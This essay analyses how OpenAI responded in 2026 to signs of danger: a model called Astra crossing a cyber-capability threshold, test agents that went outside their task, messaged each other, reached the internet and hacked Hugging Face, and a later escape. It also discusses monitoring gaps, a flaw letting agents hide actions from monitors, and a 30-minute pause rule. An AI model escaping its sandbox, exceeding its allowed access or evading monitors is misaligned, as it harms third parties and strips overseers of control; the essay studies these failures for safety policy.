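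### The threshold for Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks, and in AI research. The higher threshold for each is "Critical". A model is Critical in cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

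The planned response was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards strict enough for a Critical model. The halt had no minimum length, and OpenAI itself would decide when to end it. A group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On 6 August, after a few days of test results and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and had started to monitor everything Astra did as an agent. It also told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

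OpenAI acted within a day, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. Many people who hear a fire alarm look for confirmation before they act. OpenAI did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September, 26 days after it first suspected this.

But the written plan was to halt development, and OpenAI halted only part of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes some training and testing of Astra going ahead under the new controls while a significant number of other tasks stayed on hold. On a generous reading, the new controls were the missing safeguards, so work that met them could continue. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had a finished standard, and on 18 August it was still putting the stronger requirements in place. The framework allows both readings because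 it does not define how complete the standard has to be.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So although OpenAI had defined the threshold before Astra reached it, much of the response was not ready.

The confirmation did not lead to a new halt. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of whether users could trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch about one request in twelve. In tests based on the July attack, Sol went after systems outside its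 task 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests of a product it wanted to sell, though it did restrict access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

The safeguards can also produce false alarms. OpenAI warned that they might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If that happens often, customers will want OpenAI to make the safeguards less sensitive.

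### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It dropped the promise in February 2026, Axios reports. In its revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

This is the clearest sign that competition affects how companies plan to respond, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. The argument may also be right. If a careful company pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the pause could do more harm than good. That depends on how rivals react, which nobody had tested when Anthropic changed its policy.

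OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. It did not invoke this exception in its August announcements or in *Path to Astra*. Its decision to slow down is therefore some evidence that companies can sometimes pause despite competition, though competition may keep pauses short.

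### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had been taking a test of their hacking skills and went looking for answers outside it.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. The table combines the dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

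| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the affected service, but agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
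| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before the company whose agents were responsible did. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out.

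OpenAI stopped the tests more than seven weeks after the first signs in late May and 22 days after the alert on 27 June. It acted quickly once it recognised the problem, starting to stop the tests on the day of a new alert, identifying the victim the next day and going public the day after that.

As with the Dutch tunnel drills, the measured delay depends on when the timing starts. OpenAI acted within about a day of recognising the danger in both cases, but the time from the first sign to action was a few days with Astra and more than seven weeks with the attack. The written threshold therefore seems to have helped people recognise the danger more than it helped them act on it. Staff who tested Astra were looking for a particular ability and knew which result would matter, whereas nobody seems to have decided in advance what it would mean if agents started leaving each other messages.

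This comparison probably makes the plan look better than it was, because the attack had already put OpenAI on alert when the Astra results came in. Earlier that week, its staff had told a security conference that they were slowing down testing. There was arguably an earlier sign about Astra too. In a test on 19 July, another model from the same family gave itself administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, Axios reports. The model relied on something other agents had left behind, so the test was weaker evidence of what it could do alone. But if that test counts as the first sign, OpenAI took almost three weeks to respond to Astra's abilities instead of a few days.

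OpenAI already had an incident response plan for AI safety in July, but decided afterwards that it needed clearer rules on when to report a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. The Cook County building had a fire plan too, but few people there understood it.

### Why the early signs did not stop the tests

Doubt about the danger explains much of the delay. In June, the on-call staff received an alert and judged that the test could continue. In July, the managers handling the outage did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, or did not see why it mattered, although another team had noticed the messages in May. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It wrote this with hindsight, and staff at the time may have seen many other oddities that turned out not to matter.

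In May, the team's observations also did not reach the leaders who needed them. The team had seen what was happening, unlike the telephone operator at Woolworths, who misheard the warning.

Lack of authority is harder to assess. The on-call staff could evidently have stopped the test in June, since they considered it and decided not to. The team in May may not have had that power. OpenAI later decided to spell out who can stop a test, which suggests that this had been unclear to at least some people.

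Commercial rivalry is a weak explanation for the decision in June. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so stopping one test would have done little to hurt the company's competitive position. Rivalry may still have contributed indirectly, if the hurry to develop models left less time to monitor them.

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anyone kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, which is the explanation Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. Interviews with the staff involved could help settle this, although people might be reluctant to admit to that fear.

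Another cause was that OpenAI did not run its monitoring systems on these tests. These systems read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of trouble. As with the alarms at Wang Fuk Court, the equipment existed but was not working where people needed it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident.

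### A thirty-minute rule and a second escape

On 27 June OpenAI staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. In August the company adopted a rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

For example, suppose that ten in every 1,000 alerts are real. After half an hour, staff have correctly identified half of the real alerts and half of the false ones, and are still unsure about the rest.

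| Rule | Real incidents stopped | Real incidents missed | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only if sure that the alert is real | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pause unless sure that the alert is false | 10 | 0 | 495 |

The stricter rule stops five more real incidents but causes 495 more needless pauses, or 99 per extra incident stopped. If a needless pause lasts an hour, the rule is worthwhile when a missed incident would set work back by more than 99 hours. The July attack led OpenAI to pause some of its most important training for two weeks, which is 336 hours. With these numbers, the rule would save much more time than it lost, provided that staff kept obeying it after hundreds of false alarms.

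On 20 September a configuration error gave another research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the model and paused work on its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on the day of the incident.

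The next table compares the three responses.

| Sign | Response written in advance | First sign to action | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's test results, August | Halt development until strict enough safeguards exist | A few days | Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | A general incident plan | More than seven weeks | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned training run until 28 August |
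| Internet access, September | A general plan and the 30-minute rule | Apparently less than a day | Training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days |

The contrast between July and September is the most informative because OpenAI faced similar behaviour before and after it wrote a rule. It responded far sooner the second time, but by then it had also improved its monitoring, and nobody there could still think such behaviour was harmless. Any of these changes could explain the faster response, and it is not clear that the 30-minute rule triggered the September pause.

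How much work OpenAI paused did not closely follow the plans either. It paused training for two weeks after the July attack, for which it had only a general plan, but its response to Astra's test results was narrower than the framework's wording suggests. A company that has just been frightened may do more than its rules require.

All three signs come from one company, which supplied most of the dates itself, and they are a small part of what happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI has not published a timeline for each of these incidents like the one for July. The published cases show that an AI company can stop valuable work within a day, but not how often companies do so or how much of the speed is due to having a plan.

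### How others responded

OpenAI described the July attack as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, Axios reports, and Meta made a similar admission. One company's announcement may have led others to check their own models, or made it less embarrassing to report what they already knew. This resembles the gradual spread of concern that Grace describes.

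Governments had prepared less and were slower to act. In early August the Trump administration was still developing a process to evaluate AI models before release. Officials had briefed some companies on it, but Axios reports that they had not decided how long a review would take or how much risk to the nation would be too much. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about Astra's delay.

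Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, about five weeks after the company admitted its part in the attack. Other states had asked it to preserve documents. In Congress, lawmakers called for new measures after the security incidents, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu has published an account of one proposal, an AI Kill Switch Act. None of these steps made OpenAI stop training a model. Lack of authority therefore explains the governments' slow response better than it explains the decision of OpenAI's on-call staff in June, who could evidently have stopped the test. Doubt and disagreement about the danger could explain why governments didn't already have that authority.

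### A pause is not a cleared building

Evacuating a building leaves nobody inside for the fire to hurt, but much of OpenAI's work continued during its pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause in some aspects of training, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Other companies did not have to pause at all.

The effect on AI as a whole was therefore small. If losing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, and a pause's effect is proportional to its length, stopping all work at one company for 14 days would delay AI by less than a day and a half. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so the delay was even shorter.

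OpenAI paused to make its own systems safer, not to delay AI as a whole. The pauses helped but did not fully achieve this. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after tightening security, and 23 days later a model got onto the internet again. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape. They found further weaknesses, some of which let them reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before it resumed training.

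OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart, whereas people who leave a burning building usually wait for the fire brigade to let them back in. It did let two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but in October the groups said they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

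OpenAI has kept adding to its plans since the incidents. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. It was still working on a framework for this.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It was also training its most advanced models without live internet access, and said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These rules apply only to OpenAI, which can change them, as Anthropic changed its own in February.
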